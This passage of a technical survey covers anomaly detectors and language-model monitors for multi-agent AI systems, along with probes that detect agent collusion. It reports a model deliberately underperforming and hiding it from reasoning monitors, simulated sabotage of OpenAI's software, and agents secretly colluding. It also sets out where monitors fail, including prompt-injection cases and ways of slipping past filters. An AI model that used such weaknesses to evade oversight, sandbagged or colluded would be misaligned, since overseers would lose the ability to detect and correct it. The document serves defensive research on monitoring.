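To test the method, Wang and colleagues had groups of agents answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, and assigned some agents to spread false answers. They also tested attacks through tools and through an agent's memory. The groups ranged from sparsely connected ones to ones in which every agent could write to every other. On average, the method lowered the attack success rate by 21 to 22 percentage points for false answers to the common-sense and general-knowledge questions, 13 points for tool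 attacks and 16 points for memory attacks.

In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents answering common-sense questions, the attack success rate rose from 29.1% in round 0 to 45.9% in round 3 without a defence, and was 27.5% with one. This suggests that the defence mostly stopped false answers from spreading. With GPT-4o on mathematics, the attack hardly spread, and the defence lowered its success rate only from 10.8% to 10.0%.

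### Training without labelled attacks

Operators rarely have many labelled attacks, and a detector trained on old ones may miss a new kind. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector using only normal runs and artificial anomalies created from them.

BlindGuard places text on the nodes but not on the edges. For each agent, it joins three vectors: the embedding of the agent's own response, a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings, and the average of all agents' embeddings. A small neural network converts these into one representation, z.

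During training, BlindGuard picks some normal agents at random and corrupts their embeddings:

x̃ = x + α|x|u,

where u is a random direction of length 1 and α sets the strength of the corruption. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to x. With α = 1, the corrupted embedding therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the original.

The training objective pulls agents with the same label together and pushes normal and corrupted agents apart. For two agents i and j with the same label, the loss is

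−ln[e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) / (e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) + Σₖ e^(sᵢₖ/τ))],

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, k runs over the agents with the other label, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5, agents i and j have a similarity of 0.9, and there is one corrupted agent. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18 as the corrupted agent's similarity to i falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Miao and colleagues chose this objective over an ordinary classifier because a classifier might learn to recognise only the artificial noise. Real attacks may still be harder to detect, because a false price changes an embedding much less than random noise does.

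At run time, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all agents in the group. The system cuts the edges to and from agents with high scores. This rule assumes that most agents are sound and that sound agents resemble one another. In the toner example, the planner and executor both have +1 and the researcher has −1. If the learned representations kept these values, the researcher would have the highest anomaly score, although it is the only agent that reported the missing price. Agents with different jobs also normally write different things, so the rule works better for agents that all answer the same question than for agents with specialised roles.

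### Checking a message before it takes effect

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks messages before they reach the recipient, because cutting the links between agents after a round of messages cannot undo an order or recover leaked data.

Each node starts with an embedding of one agent's role, memory, tools and history. SAIGuard adds the embedding of the new message to the recipient's node and zeros to the others. A graph neural network then estimates how the message would affect the group, with each layer standing for one round of communication. This simulation produces one vector per agent and one for the whole system, without running the agents' language models.

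SAIGuard trains on normal runs by reconstruction, the approach LumiMAS also uses. A decoder tries to rebuild the simulated vectors, and training minimises

α × (system error) + (1 − α) × (average agent error),

where each error is the squared distance between a vector and its rebuilt version, and α sets the balance between them.

The alarm threshold is the median error in normal runs plus 3 × 1.4826 × the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. For example, a median of 0.20 and a deviation of 0.04 give a threshold of about 0.38. Agent errors and system errors have separate thresholds, and SAIGuard flags a message if any error exceeds its threshold. It blocks suspicious messages from outside the system. If somebody has altered a message between two agents, SAIGuard deletes it and asks the sender to write it again, which helps only if the sender is sound. Neither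 response removes an agent's connections.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of agents. If normal errors were independent and normally distributed, each would exceed its threshold 0.13% of the time. Checking a message in a group of eight agents involves comparing nine errors with their thresholds, so the chance of a false alarm would be 1.2%. With 80 agents, it would be about 10%. Squared errors tend to have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, which would raise these figures. Shi and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often with SAIGuard than with XG-Guard, a graph detector designed to explain its alarms, in groups of 20, 50 and 80 agents, but attack success doesn't measure how many harmless messages SAIGuard blocked.

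Part of the evidence for simulating the whole group comes from a pilot with six agents, in which a tool attack changed no agent's state by more than 3% but changed the system's state by 52%. If the system's state is an average of the agents' states, this can happen only when those states nearly cancel out and leave a small average. The 52% may therefore be large more because it is measured against that small average than because the attack grew. In a later test on poisoned memory, SAIGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.7% with the simulation and 96.0% without it, so most of the detection did not depend on the simulation.

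### How the three designs compare

Shi and colleagues ran all three defences on groups of eight agents with three attacks each. The groups formed chains, trees, stars and random networks. These are the average attack success rates:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in an agent's input | 19.3% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Attack through a tool | 54.1% | 18.1% | 28.1% | 9.6% |
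| False information in memory | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| Altered messages between agents | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 20.3% | 5.4% |

Average accuracy on the agents' tasks was 63.8% without a defence, 79.5% with G-Safeguard, 76.1% with BlindGuard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. These figures reflect both detection and response, so they do not show which detector best recognises an attack. SAIGuard has an advantage because it can block a message before an agent acts on it.

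Training on labelled attacks gave G-Safeguard a clear advantage over BlindGuard on tool attacks but almost none on poisoned memory, and BlindGuard did better on altered messages. The comparison comes from SAIGuard's developers, so independent tests on shared data, such as the MAADBench benchmark, would be stronger evidence.

### Learning normal execution from logs

Solomon and colleagues presented LumiMAS at the 2026 conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems (AAMAS). It has three layers and learns from the order and content of logged events rather than building a graph.

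LumiMAS logs every language-model call, tool use and error, as well as when the application and each agent start and finish. These events exist on most agent platforms, so the same logger works on CrewAI and LangGraph, two common ones.

The detector computes 35 execution figures for each period in which an agent works. The autoencoders for execution figures and for text use a recurrent network to read their data as sequences, so they can learn that a long search by the researcher normally comes before a short order by the executor. In a travel-planning application, the combined autoencoder takes 64 numbers from the execution autoencoder and 32 from the text autoencoder.

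**Explanation.** If the detector raises an alarm, one language-model agent classifies the problem and a second looks for the agent that introduced it.

Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on seven applications:

| Application | Platform | Agents | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip Planner | CrewAI | 3 | Malicious instructions from the user |
| Trip Planner | LangGraph | 3 | Malicious instructions from the user |
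| GenFic, a story writer | LangGraph | 5 | Malicious instructions from the user |
| Instagram Post | CrewAI | 5 | Malicious instructions on a web page |
| Real Estate Team | CrewAI | 3 | False information in a document database |
| HalluCheck, a question-answering test | CrewAI | 3 | Hallucination |
| BiasCheck, a test with stereotype questions | CrewAI | 3 | Bias |

The next table compares the combined detector with a GPT-4o judge that read each agent's input and output. The results are for the CrewAI applications with GPT-4o mini as the agents' model.

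| Fault | LumiMAS: recall | LumiMAS: false-positive rate | Judge: recall | Judge: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions from the user | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

LumiMAS takes 0.057 seconds per decision, while the fastest language-model baseline takes 8.448 seconds. It keeps its speed advantage in larger groups, taking 0.157 seconds per decision with ten agents. Training the combined detector took about five minutes on a graphics processor or 68 minutes on an ordinary one.

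The combined detector failed on the poisoned database, where it flagged normal runs slightly more often than attacked ones. The execution figures show almost no sign of this attack, so they mostly add noise. The text detector alone had an F1 score of 0.714, against 0.536 for the combined one. Joining the two kinds of data before compression raised the score to 0.745, but this version was worse at detecting hallucination and bias.

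The results also depend on which model the agents use. On the poisoned database, the combined detector was right 73% of the time when the agents used o3-mini and 48% of the time when they used GPT-4o mini.

### From an alarm to an explanation

The classifying agent in LumiMAS chooses among five kinds of fault and "benign", so it can also withdraw an alarm. Averaged over the five CrewAI applications, including three variants of malicious instructions from the user, it cut the combined detector's false-positive rate from 28% to 10%, but recall also fell from 76% to 68%. Average decision times rose to between 6.6 and 12.7 seconds, so a system that waits for the classification responds more slowly than one that acts on the first alarm.

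The second agent reads the log in order and names the agent where the fault first appeared. It was better than the language-model baselines at tracing attacks and slightly worse at tracing hallucinations and bias. However, it starts from the classification, which often labels attacks as hallucinations, so its account of the cause can be based on the wrong type of fault.

Solomon and colleagues scored the explanations on whether they identified the right pattern, gave evidence and covered both the type and the source of the fault. The explanations averaged 7.5 out of 10 under an automatic scoring rule and 7.3 from three experts. However, the rule scored explanations of malicious user instructions highest (8.1) and those of bias lowest (6.9), whereas the experts scored bias highest (7.6) and malicious user instructions lowest (6.9). The rule is therefore a poor guide to which explanations experts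 find useful. The experts also saw the correct label for each case, which an overseer would not have.

### Comparing a run with the system's design

*MAStitch* (Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, AAMAS 2026), the companion detector, replaces the learned baseline with the system's configuration: its roles, goals, tools, tasks and expected outputs. For example, if the configuration gives the researcher agent only a search tool, an attempt to place an order is suspicious even in the first run.

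MAStitch divides the log into parts, each covering one agent from start to finish. A language-model agent compares each part with that agent's configuration and rates how seriously it deviates on a scale from 0 to 100. A second language-model agent uses these findings to estimate the likelihood that the whole system is compromised. Either a high score for one part or a high overall estimate triggers an alarm, so the method can respond to a sudden fault or to several small ones. Both agents can search the internet to check claims. SentinelAgent also uses a language model, but combines it with a graph of the run.

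On logs from the LumiMAS project, the accuracy of MAStitch, LumiMAS and a simple language-model judge was as follows:

| Fault | LumiMAS | Simple judge | MAStitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information in the user's input | 81.5% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| Input that wastes the system's resources | 86.5% | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| Hidden instruction aimed at one agent | 62.0% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 97.0% | 74.5% | 96.5% |
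| Insecure code | 55.5% | 63.0% | 78.0% |
| False information in a database | 50.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |

MAStitch had an average F1 score of 0.900 and a false-positive rate of 7.8%. Without the configuration, its average recall fell from 88% to 78% and its false-positive rate rose to 10%. The simple judge did better than MAStitch on both kinds of false information, so extra analysis does not help with every fault. The tests left out hallucination and bias.

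The method needs no training, but Vaknin and colleagues used labelled runs of one application to set its thresholds. Each decision took about 12.7 seconds and 60,000 tokens. They note that the method's agents can hallucinate and that an attacker may be able to influence them.

### Which detectors can act during a run

SAIGuard can act earliest because the system holds each message until the check is complete. In the toner run, it would check the planner's message before the executor could act on it. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard need every agent's response for the round. If that round includes the order, they can only prevent the planner's claim from affecting later rounds.

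LumiMAS has to wait for each agent's finished record, and Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on logs of complete runs. MAStitch can raise an alarm once it has analysed a suspicious part of the log, without analysing the rest, but each part must be complete before MAStitch can analyse it.

All five methods use new data as it arrives, but their trained weights and alarm thresholds stay fixed during a run, so none relearns what normal behaviour is. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard analyse the graph again after each round, SAIGuard tests each new message, and MAStitch adds each agent's record to its overall assessment.

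### What happens when the group changes

A graph neural network applies the same calculation to every node, so it can process a graph with more agents or different connections without retraining. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard lowered attack success by 20 to 39 percentage points in larger groups. But a network that can process a larger graph may still detect anomalies poorly in it. If the network averages over agents, a change in one agent shifts the average a tenth as much in a group of 80 as in a group of eight. Agents in new roles can also produce text unlike any in its training data.

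Responding to an alarm can change the structure of the group. If G-Safeguard flags the planner and isolates it, the executor receives no further instructions and the toner order stops. Shi and colleagues point out that the damage is greatest when the isolated agent is central to the group. The remaining agents may also behave unusually because they lack information, which could set off more alarms.

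LumiMAS is sensitive to changes in what agents can do. When Solomon and colleagues gave the travel-planning agents a weather tool, the false-positive rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%. An operator should therefore retrain the detector after adding a tool.

MAStitch avoids retraining by extracting the configuration again after a change. It then treats everything in the configuration as intended. If someone adds a purchasing tool to the researcher agent without permission, MAStitch may accept the tool's use as normal, so the operator has to control who can edit the configuration.

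## What does a language model add when it reads the transcripts?

The graph detectors in the previous section compare embeddings, and a sentence with last month's price can have almost the same embedding as one with today's. A language-model monitor instead reads the text of a trace, or part of one, and judges whether the agents' behaviour is abnormal.

Suppose that in the toner run with last month's price, the researcher's message at step 6 is "None of the three suppliers lists a price today", and the planner's message at step 7 is "Order from supplier B at €184". Telemetry shows only ordinary steps, and €184 is below the €200 limit. A language-model monitor can detect that no agent in this run found the €184 price, and it can quote both messages to the overseer. It doesn't need a baseline of earlier runs, because the contradiction is within this run.

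### From a trace to a score

For the toner system, the monitor's prompt could contain the manager's request, each agent's role and tools, the recorded steps, and a question such as "Does every price in an order come from a page that an agent opened in this run?" A general question, such as "Is anything here suspicious?", covers more kinds of fault but does not define what counts as suspicious.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for the company's flagship model, describes a general monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It looks for signs that the agent has gone beyond the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes that nobody requested. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the agent instead of holding each step until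 it has been checked, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

There are several ways to turn the model's judgement into a score:

- The model writes a number, such as the 0 to 100 rating in MAStitch. Models tend to favour round numbers, so many steps end up with the same score and the operator cannot adjust the threshold finely.
- The model chooses a category and a severity level. IT Brief UK reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor did this for the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of the end of each session.
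- The monitoring software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word and computes p(yes)/(p(yes) + p(no)). With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, the score is 0.75. Many providers do not return these probabilities.

The operator can treat the language model's score for a step like any other anomaly score and rank it among the scores of normal runs to get a conformal p-value. A raw score of 0.75 does not mean that the step has a 75% chance of being harmful.

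### Long traces

The toner run has 3,335 tokens, which any current model can read at once. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, so even long traces often fit. The larger problem is the cost of rereading them. If a run has 500 steps of 400 tokens each, reading it once at the end covers 200,000 tokens and costs $2 at Astra's list price of $10 per million. A monitor that rereads the whole trace after every step processes about 50 million tokens, which costs about $500. Storing the text that the model has already processed, and rereading it from storage, lowers this to about $52 at list prices. These figures exclude the cost of the monitor's answers.

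To save money, the operator can show the monitor only the latest steps, one agent's part of the trace, or a summary of everything so far, but each option can remove the evidence. A window that starts at step 7 leaves out the researcher's report. A summary such as "The researcher checked the suppliers and the planner passed on a price" is accurate but omits the contradiction. A safer summary keeps the original request, all prices and permissions, and the exact text of any step that the agents cannot undo.

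A monitor may not use all of a trace, even if the trace fits in its input. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes tests of seven monitors on agent traces of 2 to 64 turns. In one condition, a single trace contained no information that could separate the two classes, and accuracy stayed near 50% at every length. In another, the monitors received a pair of traces and a rule. Average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but no individual monitor followed this pattern. Two were near-perfect on short traces but barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-trace results did not predict this drop, so an operator should test a monitor on traces as long as those it will read in deployment.

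### SentinelAgent

SentinelAgent (He et al.) combines a language-model monitor with a graph. Unlike a communication graph, this graph has nodes for tools as well as agents, and its edges include tool calls and written reasoning.

Before the agents start, SentinelAgent reads the system's configuration and builds a static graph of the permitted interactions. A language model lists normal and abnormal behaviour for each role, and security experts correct the list and add attack paths. The list focuses on paths that could do harm given each agent's tools and permissions, because treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause too many false alarms. During the run, SentinelAgent collects events through OpenTelemetry and adds them to a dynamic execution graph, with their times, message contents and tool arguments.

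It then makes three kinds of check:

- **Node.** Does an agent or tool behave according to its role? Fixed rules check permissions, and Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, looks for attempts to override an agent's rules and for made-up tool calls.
- **Edge.** Does a message or tool call carry malicious instructions, or change the task without authority? LlamaFirewall, an open-source security tool, checks whether the exchange still fits the task.
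- **Path.** Does a sequence of steps match a known attack path, even if each step looks harmless?

When a path matches, SentinelAgent repeats the node and edge checks along it with a lower alarm threshold. This makes sense statistically, because if a match raises the odds of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, each step needs only a hundredth as much further evidence to reach the same final odds. If the second check finds an abnormal step, SentinelAgent reports where the attack entered, how it spread and which weakness it used at each node. Otherwise it passes the path to security staff, who decide whether anything is wrong.

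The first case study is an email assistant with a classifier, a summariser and a responder. In one attack, an email posing as an HR notice asked the assistant to forward it, and the responder sent the email's malicious link to a third person. In the other, a stranger asked what the user was doing, and the responder checked the calendar and replied that the user was busy with his wife's dinner. Both runs follow routes that the assistant also uses for legitimate email, so a monitor cannot detect either attack from the route alone. In the printed trace of the second attack, the responder used the calendar tool as its instructions required. The problem is how much the reply reveals, which a monitor can judge only by reading it.

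The second case study is Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft in which an orchestrator directs agents that read files, browse the web and run code. A user asked the system to open a file that contained instructions to run a script. The orchestrator passed on the instructions, and the executing agent uploaded a local settings file to an outside server. The path is more informative here because SentinelAgent had a stored pattern for this kind of attack and could trace the chain from the request to the unsafe code.

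He et al. report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks, but the case studies do not establish its error rates. The researchers created the attacks and had already identified the attack paths. Their appendix contains six attack traces. Even if a monitor caught six out of six independent attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%, since a monitor with that miss rate has a 5% chance of catching six in a row. He et al. also do not report how many false alarms SentinelAgent raised on normal runs.

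### Cascades

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) found in *MAADBENCH* that language-model monitors cost about a hundred times as much as conventional detectors. They suggested reducing the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap filter scores every step and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor. OpenAI uses a cascade to prevent misuse of Astra. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the response.

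Suppose 1,000 agents take 100,000 steps an hour, ten of them harmful, and that:

- The filter passes 90% of harmful steps and 2% of normal ones, takes 0.06 seconds and costs $0.0006 per step.
- The monitor catches 80% of the harmful steps it reads and raises a false alarm on 1% of the normal ones. It takes 8.4 seconds per step, like the fastest language-model judge in the LumiMAS comparison.
- For each step, the monitor reads 5,000 tokens and writes 200. At Astra's list prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens, this costs $0.05 + $0.01 = $0.06.

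The filter then passes about 2,000 normal steps and nine harmful ones.

| Per hour | Monitor reads every step | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $6,000 | $181 |
| Copies of the monitor needed | 233 | 5 |
| Average delay per step | 8.4 s | 0.23 s |
| Harmful steps caught, out of 10 | 8 | 7.2 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 20 |

The cascade costs 3% as much and raises precision from 0.8% to 26%, but it still takes about 8.5 seconds to raise an alarm for each harmful step it catches. If the system holds suspicious steps until the monitor finishes, a normal eight-step run has about a 15% chance of being delayed at least once.

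Overall recall is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% if the monitor catches 80% of the harmful steps that get through the filter. If it instead catches 80% of all harmful steps, overall recall is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many of the same steps both detectors miss. The false-alarm figures are less certain, because steps that pass the filter look unusual and the monitor may raise false alarms on more than 1% of them.

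The choice of filter limits which faults the cascade can find. If the filter reads only telemetry, the planner's message about last month's price looks normal and has only a 2% chance of reaching the monitor. Overall recall for this fault is then 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6%, and even a perfect monitor would raise it only to 2%. The operator can avoid this by sending every purchase, deletion or other irreversible action directly to the monitor. If one step in eight is a purchase, this adds about $750 an hour to the cost of monitoring.

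Checking a random sample of the steps the filter rejects can reveal what it misses, but only slowly. In this example the filter misses one harmful step an hour, so a 1% sample would lead to a true alarm about once every 125 hours. An update to the agents' model could also make the filter pass 20% of steps instead of 2%, which would raise the hourly cost to about $1,260 and the number of monitor copies needed from five to 47.

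### The monitor's own errors

He and colleagues acknowledge that SentinelAgent can hallucinate, give inconsistent results and react to malicious text, because it runs on language models itself.

A model can give different scores when it reads the same trace twice. If the monitor reads the same steps repeatedly, false alarms build up as they do with repeated significance tests. Averaging several readings makes the score steadier but requires more model calls, and it does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In OpenAI's tests, for example, long written reasoning confused the monitor about whether an agent had received approval before or after it ran some code. Operators can measure inconsistency by having the monitor rescore a fixed set of traces, and should repeat this after every update to the monitor's model.

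If the monitor runs on the same model as the planner, it may make the same mistakes, such as reading a price without tax as the full price. Suppose the planner makes such mistakes in 5% of runs. A monitor that misses 20% of them leaves 1% of runs with an undetected mistake, while one that misses 60% because it reads prices the same way leaves 3%. A different model may help, but models trained on similar text can still share errors. For some facts, a calculation or a check against the supplier's records is more independent than another model's opinion.

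**Exposure to the agents' text.** The monitor reads messages from agents that may be faulty, and web pages or files from people who may be hostile. It may believe false explanations in that text or follow instructions in it. He et al. assume in their description of possible attacks that nobody has compromised SentinelAgent, so their case studies do not test this risk. An operator can reduce the risk by marking the trace clearly as evidence, giving the monitor no tools, and keeping some checks that do not interpret free text, such as rules about which agent may use which tool.

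### Monitoring written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can explain a contradiction like the planner's. It can also help distinguish deliberate underperformance from inability, which can look the same in the agent's actions.

Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. In March 2026, The Decoder reported on a study in which reasoning models almost always failed to control their written reasoning when asked to. OpenAI considered this encouraging, because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot disguise it either.

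In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect its misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company added that these findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

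This caveat covers only part of the evidence, because OpenAI also found a decrease in tests without such instructions. In these tests, Astra performed a task and Sol, as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the researchers added a hint to a task and asked the monitor whether it had influenced Astra's answer. They repeated the tests with monitors that could read different parts of the record:

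| What the monitor read besides the task | Monitorability of Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decrease in the first row came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. In a few tests, a gap remained even when both models' reasoning was equally long. For example, adding a patient's opinion to health questions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The higher scores for actions are only partly good news. Astra's final answers mentioned the hints more often, but in another test it scored higher because it was worse at hiding prohibited material, not because it made less effort to hide it.

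Astra also had much more control over its reasoning than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

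Monitors that read everything did much better when the misbehaviour required visible actions. In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own software, a sensitive monitor that read the full record almost always caught Astra, although the company's production system did not always give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert its security team. Astra also failed to hide long calculations inside unrelated text. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without written reasoning.

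But that set of tasks is growing. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

Researchers disagree more about where this decrease will lead than about the decrease itself. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped architecture, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. They worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture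 did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still investigating the cause.

Operators who use a model through an application programming interface (API) may see little of its reasoning. OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the API did not always return summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. A monitor for such a system should therefore be able to work from messages, actions and tool results alone. Where reasoning is available, it can support an alarm, but a plausible explanation should not be enough to cancel an alarm based on the agent's actions.

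## What can activations show that transcripts do not?

An agent can leave incriminating information out of its messages and written reasoning, but the model behind it still has to process that information, so a probe can sometimes detect it in the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model uses to represent each token, and each layer recalculates them. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), has 64 layers and computes 5,120 of these numbers per token in each layer.

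### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If z is the list of activations and d the list of weights, the score is s = z·d. For example, z = (1.5, −1.0, 2.0) and d = (0.8, −0.6, 0) give a score of 1.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.8. The third activation has no effect because its weight is zero.

The weights come from labelled examples. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish agents that secretly coordinate from honest ones. They recorded activations at the last token of each agent's public messages, in five layers near the middle of the model, and rescaled every activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best separated the two groups, and scaled those weights so that d had length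 1.

More complicated probes did worse in new situations. With Qwen3-32B, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.81 on scenarios unlike the training data, compared with 0.56 for a small neural network. A linear probe also needs only a few thousand multiplications to score a message once the system has captured the activations.

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be the property the developer had in mind. In the training runs, only the colluders had secret instructions in their system prompts. Rose and colleagues varied the names and writing styles, and made some honest agents forceful so that the probe could not rely on tone. They also trained a control probe on honest agents split at random into two groups, and it did no better than chance. This makes a general fault in the data processing less likely. But neither group of honest agents had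 secret instructions, so the control cannot rule out that the main probe detects the presence of those instructions rather than collusion.

### Why collusion has to be judged across agents

Collusion is secret coordination by some of the agents. In one of Rose and colleagues' scenarios, two stock analysts want a committee to buy a particular share. One praises the company and the other raises doubts about its competitors. Each argument is defensible, but the analysts have secretly agreed to make them together.

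In practice, Rose and colleagues count two or more agents as colluding if they have communicated, directly or through others, and all take a harmful action. Ideally they would also require that the communication caused the action, but checking this means rerunning the system without the messages. Without that requirement, two agents that exchange greetings and then independently make the same harmful mistake would count as colluding.

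The monitor has no information about which agents might be involved. A group of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 subgroups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 1,048,555 for twenty.

### A test for an unknown subgroup

HELIOS, the framework that Rose and colleagues propose, treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses:

- H₀: no agents collude.
- H₁: at least one subgroup G colludes, and the monitor does not know which.

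H₁ is a composite hypothesis because it covers many possibilities. To test it, suppose that honest agents' probe scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that colluders' scores have mean δ instead, and that all scores are independent. An agent's score s is then exp(δs − δ²/2) times as probable if the agent colludes as if it does not. For a subgroup of k agents, the monitor multiplies these ratios:

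Λ(G) = exp(δ × (sum of the scores in G) − kδ²/2).

There are two common ways to deal with the unknown subgroup. The generalised likelihood ratio is the largest Λ(G) over all subgroups. The average likelihood ratio is a mean of Λ(G) that gives more weight to subgroups the operator considers more likely.

Suppose the toner system has a fourth agent, an auditor, and the probe scores are 2.0 for the planner, 1.8 for the researcher, −0.5 for the executor and −0.9 for the auditor. With δ = 1, the ratios are:

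| Subgroup | Λ(G) |
|---|---|
| Planner, researcher | 16.4 |
| Planner, executor | 1.6 |
| Planner, auditor | 1.1 |
| Researcher, executor | 1.3 |
| Researcher, auditor | 0.9 |
| Executor, auditor | 0.1 |
| Planner, researcher, executor | 6.0 |
| Planner, researcher, auditor | 4.1 |
| Planner, executor, auditor | 0.4 |
| Researcher, executor, auditor | 0.3 |
| All four | 1.5 |

The generalised ratio is 16.4, and the equally weighted average is 3.1. If δ is unknown, the generalised ratio also uses the best-fitting δ, which for the planner and researcher is their mean score of 1.9. With the same scores, the ratio then rises to exp(3.61), or about 37.

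The two statistics therefore need different alarm thresholds. When nobody colludes, the average has an expected value of 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. A threshold of 20 is cautious but needs no simulation. The generalised ratio has no such simple limit, because the monitor picks the subgroup after seeing the scores.

Two of the five methods that Rose and colleagues tested can be derived from generalised likelihood ratios. Peak Suspicion uses the highest score, which follows if only one member of the colluding subgroup has a raised score and the normal mean is known. Deception Split assumes that two of the four agents collude and that the normal mean is unknown. The best-fitting subgroup is then the two agents with the highest scores, and the logarithm of the ratio is D²/2, where D is the mean of the top two scores minus the mean of the bottom two.

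Both derivations assume that the scores are independent. Agents that read the same discussion are likely to break this assumption, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that it will generally not hold.

### Why no statistic is known to be best in every case

The next table shows the results of both methods on the scores above and on a second set. The thresholds give each method a 5% false-alarm rate if the assumptions hold.

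| Scores | Peak Suspicion (alarm at 2.23) | Deception Split (alarm at 2.39) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, −0.5, −0.9 | 2.0, no alarm | 2.6, alarm |
| 2.6, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 2.6, alarm | 1.5, no alarm |

The most powerful test would add the planner's and researcher's scores if only those two could collude, and the executor's and auditor's scores if only they could. No single test can do both, so in this simple model no test is best against every subgroup. For the general problem, Rose and colleagues say only that nobody has found such a test and that it probably does not exist.

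The best test still depends on δ even if we treat all agents alike. The average likelihood ratio over pairs ranks cases in nearly the same order as the sum of all the scores when δ is small, but depends mostly on the highest-scoring pair when δ is large.

Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, show which test is best under stronger assumptions. If all possible subgroups have the same size and are equally likely, and δ is known, raising an alarm when the average likelihood ratio exceeds 1 gives the smallest sum of the false-alarm probability and the average miss probability. This rule gives both errors equal weight, so it would raise too many false alarms where collusion is rare.

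They also give conditions under which simpler tests work. For 1,000 agents and a combined error of at most 10%, their bounds guarantee success for the following values of δ:

| Colluders | Sum of all scores | Best-scoring subgroup of the right size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 or more | 4.8 or more |
| 100 | 1.5 or more | 3.0 or more |

The tests may work for smaller values too, but here again the better choice depends on the number of colluders.

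Averaging may be a good compromise when that number is unknown. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, simulated sets of 10,000 and 1,000,000 scores in which a few were raised. Of two established tests, one did better when fewer than about 10 in 10,000 were raised and the other when more were. An average likelihood ratio did well in both cases. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, found a similar pattern for signals that fill one unbroken stretch of a sequence. The maximum was optimal only for the shortest signals, while the average was optimal for all longer ones. These results do not carry over directly to four agents, and Rose and colleagues did not include the average likelihood ratio among their five methods.

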